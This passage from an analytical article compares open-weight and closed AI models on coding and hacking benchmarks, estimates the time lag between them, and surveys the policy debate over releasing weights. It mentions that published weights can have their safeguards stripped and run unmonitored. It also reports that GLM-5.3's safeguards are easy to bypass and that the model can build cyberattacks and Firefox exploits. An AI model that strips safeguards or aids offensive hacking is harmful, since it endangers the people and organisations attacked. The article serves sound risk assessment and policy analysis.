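Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Badertdinov and colleagues mention that other researchers had already trained open-source coding agents on SWE-bench Extra, an earlier Nebius dataset. Such training doesn't reveal the answers, but it may improve a model's ability to fix issues more than its other programming skills. Developers of closed models can use the same public data.

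A task whose tests are so flawed that no model can pass it lowers every score and narrows the gap. Such tasks are common even in curated sets. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation five months later, when an audit found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken.

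Impossible tasks narrowed the February gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 by less than a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 43 of the 57 tasks at least once, so at most 14 were impossible. Without those 14, Opus 4.6 would score 86.5% and GLM-5 83.3%, and the gap would be 3.3 points instead of 2.5.

Nebius earns money by hosting open-weight models, so a narrow gap between open and closed models on its leaderboard helps it sell that service. When it launched its hosting service, Token Factory, in November 2025, Nebius (2025) advertised more than 60 open-weight models and warned that "relying on closed models can create scaling bottlenecks". Its *Run open models at production scale* now promotes Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, with coding agents among the suggested uses.

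There is no evidence that this interest has affected the scores. Closed models led every table from January 2025 to February 2026, and Nebius publishes the tasks, so outsiders can repeat the runs. The interest is a better reason to be wary of the commentary than of the scores, for example the remark in January that open-weight models were catching up.

### Other coding tests in 2026

On some tests from August and September 2026, the gap had nearly disappeared. In Vals AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three fewer of the 500 tasks than Claude Opus 5. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reported that on its own test, Opus 5 passed 58 of 63 runs and the open-weight Kimi K3 passed 57.

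Scores this high can hide a real difference between models. For example, one model might get 99% of steps right and another 98%, on tasks where every step must succeed.

| Steps in the task | 99% model solves | 98% model solves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 |

The models are the same in every row, but the gap is five times as wide at 50 steps as at 5. On very long tasks it shrinks again because both models mostly fail, although the better one solves more than seven times as many as the other. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so the figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that differences between models are clearest on tests where the best score is well away from 0% and 100%.

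Human reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a programmer more than an hour. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45, and Opus 5 missed four. Since many tasks in the benchmark have faulty tests, DeepSeek's perfect score may be partly due to leaked answers.

Newer benchmarks use longer tasks and try to prevent leaks. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never submitted to the projects, so there is no public fix to memorize. Hand-written tests check what the program does, not how the model wrote it, and every model runs four times in mini-SWE-agent.

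FrontierSWE's tasks are much longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 projects with a budget of 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Models get partial credit from 0 to 100%, so two incomplete solutions can get different scores. Each model runs five times at maximum effort.

SWE-Bench ProMax compares open-weight and closed models directly on large tasks. Its 170 tasks, in seven languages, require changes to 11.5 files and 262 lines on average, whereas 86% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks involve a single file. Experts rewrote every description and removed unfair tests. GPT-5.2 had the best closed score, 41.2%, and GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 tied for the best open-weight score, 36.5%. The gap of 4.7 points, or eight tasks, is modest for tasks this large and supports the case that open-weight models are close. But Shi and colleagues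 tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and not the stronger Opus 4.6, so the best closed score may be too low.

The gap is much wider on Senior SWE-Bench, which also grades code quality. A solution counts as "tasteful" only if it passes the tests and meets standards such as avoiding bloat and following the project's conventions. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 34.7% (33 of 95 tasks). The best open-weight model, MiniMax M3, scored 21.1%, and Kimi K3 scored 20.2%. Both beat Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier closed model, which scored 18.1%.

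The judges of code quality in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, come from the same two companies as the three leaders and may prefer code in a familiar style. The margin of error is also large. Although the three leaders tied, only 13 tasks were solved by all of them, and pairs of them disagreed on about 29% of tasks on average. Still, the leaders' lead of 13 tasks out of 95 is far bigger than a lead of 1.4 out of 57.

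Opus 5 scored 45.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 37.2% on the coding index from Revelo, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 96.4% | 0.6 |
| Ruby on Rails | Claude Opus 5, 92% | Kimi K3, 90% | 1.6 |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | GPT-5.2, 41.2% | GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, 36.5% | 4.7 |
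| Revelo | Claude Opus 5, 45.6% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 37.2% | 8.4 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 34.7% | MiniMax M3, 21.1% | 13.6 |

The two tests near their ceiling have the smallest gaps, as expected from the step example. But the tests also differ in their models, scaffolds and grading, not only in difficulty. The best open-weight model also varies by test. MiniMax M3 was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on Senior SWE-Bench, but in Revelo's results it scored 13.9% and Kimi K3 scored 33.9%. Choosing the best open-weight model separately for each test makes the group look stronger than any single model a user could pick in advance.

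The most favourable result for open-weight models on unpublished work comes from Databricks, a data and AI company. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues turned recent changes by the company's engineers into tasks, checked each by hand and hid the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks and cost $1.94 per task. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was statistically tied with it and cost $1.28 per task. Gaba and colleagues conclude that open models can now handle even their hardest tasks.

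The tasks were private, so memorized fixes can't explain the tie. But each change was confined to a few modules, and Databricks chose tasks to represent its engineers' typical work, most of which it rates as low or medium complexity. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 on three other tests, by 5.8 points at Vals AI, 8.3 at Revelo and about 12 on the Ruby on Rails test. The Databricks result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 can replace Opus 4.8 for much of one company's routine programming, but weaker evidence about long projects, which its tasks do not include.

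## What would a narrow gap mean for the spread of capabilities?

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it, and can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer loses that control by publishing the weights, because anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored on a private system. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

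If the gap is narrow, an ability that closed developers can restrict today will soon be available to everyone, and no one will be able to withdraw it later.

### From a score gap to a time lag

The time lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It matters more for policy than the score gap because it measures how long governments and companies have to act. AISI describes it as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

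The same score gap can mean a short lag or a long one, depending on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If it had doubled every 11 months instead, the same ratio would mean a lag of 8.8 months.

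GLM-5 ranked between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-rebench's February 2026 scores. It came out on 11 February, two months after GPT-5.2, while Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. Closed models therefore reached GLM-5's level between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which gives a rough estimate of two to four and a half months for GLM-5's lag.

GLM-5 looks much further behind than it does on SWE-rebench when measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI scores GLM-5 at 146.6, Opus 4.6 at 155.3, and o3, which OpenAI released ten months before GLM-5, at 147.3. The error range for GLM-5 is about 144 to 153, so the ten-month lag is uncertain, but a model can clearly be closer to the frontier in code repair than in general capability.

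### The estimates from 2026

Most estimates of the gap are based on when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. They differ mainly in the tests they use.

Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI in May and found that the best open-weight models since January had been four months behind on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes how Epoch repeated the analysis in October using only hacking tests.

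The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs open-weight models on its own cloud servers. It scores them using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so that models tested on different tasks can be compared on one scale. Gaining 400 points on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its benchmarks in the spring and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

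AISI tested models with 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and with longer attacks on simulated company networks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the research firm SemiAnalysis built a composite score from four tests of programming, web research and office work. The newest estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, where the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and counted from the day each model's weights became public.

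| Estimate | Published | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | agent tasks | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
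| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. They define three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

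That trend is drawn through three eras, and the 6-month result is well short of a halving. It also measures how long open models take to reach a fixed target, while closed models keep improving. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in this era, so they would release about three more in 4.8 months.

Raschka's figures show no steady decline in the lag between open-weight and closed models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

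Open-weight models may have gained more on closed models in coding, which SWE-rebench measures, than in any other field. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post from June 2026, tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on 18 benchmarks. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, while the average across all 18 stayed just under five months.

There are two reasons to think the true lag is longer than most of these figures. First, developers can train for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Second, closed developers delay releasing finished models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic may have completed Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable. Counting from the end of training rather than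 release would add almost four months to the lag behind that model.

### Who can run these models?

Few individuals own a machine that can run GLM-5, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent one. A model's weights have to fit in memory, and GLM-5 reportedly has 744 billion of them. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they take up 744 GB. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 GB, so GLM-5 needs at least six of them, plus room for the text it is working on. CAISI ran the later GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on H200s and newer chips, and reproduced its developer's scores on two benchmarks.

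Qwen3.5-27B's 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB when stored at 4 bits each, so the model fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. It scored 58.9% on the February tasks, less than one task behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60.0%. Compressing a model to 4 bits can lower its score, so a home user might not get 58.9%. Still, the result is consistent with an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

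Most users will rent a model by the token instead. The table gives SWE-rebench's average cost per attempt for February. The last column shows that cost divided by the resolved rate, because failed attempts cost money too.

| Model | Type | Resolved rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | open-weight | 59.6% | $0.14 | $0.23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 58.5% | $0.21 | $0.36 |
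| Qwen3.5-27B | open-weight | 58.9% | $0.53 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | closed | 64.4% | $0.62 | $0.96 |
| GLM-5 | open-weight | 62.8% | $0.76 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 65.3% | $1.12 | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 60.0% | $1.18 | $1.97 |

Step-3.5-Flash matched Sonnet 4.5 at about an eighth of the price. But open-weight models are not always cheaper, since GPT-5.2 cost less than GLM-5 and solved more tasks.

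AISI found larger savings in its hacking tests. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices help both attackers who want to try many targets and defenders who have a lot of code to check.

### From repairing code to hacking

SWE-rebench does not measure hacking. Hacking requires some of the same skills, since an attacker also has to find faults in unfamiliar code, run commands and learn from errors. But a model that is good at fixing code may be much worse at hacking, as CAISI's July results show.

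| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on the repair test but scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on the other two. One of those, PortBench, is a programming test that CAISI keeps private, so the difference is not limited to hacking.

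Kimi K3 had a similar profile. Cloutier and colleagues say it may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their composite of agent tasks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest closed models at hacking.

Models differ more on long attacks. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 before stalling. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, although CAISI had scored it within two points of GLM-5.2 at repairs. The network had no active defenders, so these results may overstate how well the models would do against a defended one.

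Open-weight models have nevertheless become dangerous. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but there is also independent evidence of the danger. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing.

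Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 is somewhat less capable, because six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Closed models have since improved. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public versions keep. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*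 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

If the July lag of four to seven months still holds, an open-weight model could reach that level in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of projection because its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that closed models have made since April.

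### Do open models depend on closed ones?

The lag may depend partly on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and its rivals reverse-engineer it. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write, "especially when you factor in distillation." How much distillation contributes is disputed, and outsiders can rarely check. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with a full account of the training data.

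Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with heavy copying, since copying an ability should take less compute than developing it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, close to the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5 with about eleven times as many (6.6 × 10²⁵), though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. But training methods also improved during those six months, which could have reduced the compute Moonshot needed even if it didn't use other models' outputs.

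How much anyone can control the lag between closed and open-weight models depends partly on how open developers catch up. If they rely on closed models' outputs, a closed model always has to come first, and its developer could lengthen the lag by delaying general access or blocking users who collect outputs in bulk. If they rely mostly on their own research, those measures would do little, and open-weight models could eventually take the lead.

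Mythos provides a small test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, and Cloutier and colleagues date Fable's public release to early June. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so it had about two months to train on Fable's outputs. That is a short time, but not short enough to rule it out. Z.ai could also have learned from older closed models.

### Prepare, restrict or publish

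Those who favour caution point out that attackers can adopt a new model faster than defenders can secure their systems. Fasano and colleagues say that restricting Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, "giving them a head start before malicious actors had access to similarly capable models". On this view, a shorter lag makes preparation more urgent. AISI draws the same conclusion and wants organisations to strengthen basic security and use AI for defence.

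Others would go further and stop some releases. The critic Papadatos says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need these models too. The same article reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Organisations outside Anthropic's programme had no access to Mythos Preview in April, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and use it to check private code without sending that code to another company. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help defenders.

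In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign of "the system working", because more people and money were going into repairs. But he expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations that can install a fix quickly and hardest to defend for Papadatos's hospital.

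The argument for openness goes beyond security. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, and that users of an open-weight model can build on it without a provider changing or withdrawing it. Mozilla stresses independence, citing a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes, "They own it, and that is the whole idea," and compares today's AI companies to the company that once tried to control access to the web.

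Mozilla's examples are small, specialised models, which a limit on the models most capable of hacking would not affect. Such a limit is harder to reconcile with competition. An open-weight model puts pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices only if it is nearly as good as their models, and at present a model that good at programming may also be dangerous.

Any limit would also have to reach Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models. Raschka's figures suggest that a ban covering only American models would achieve little. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, so removing Ergo would not have given defenders any more time. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White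 House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly exclude open models too.
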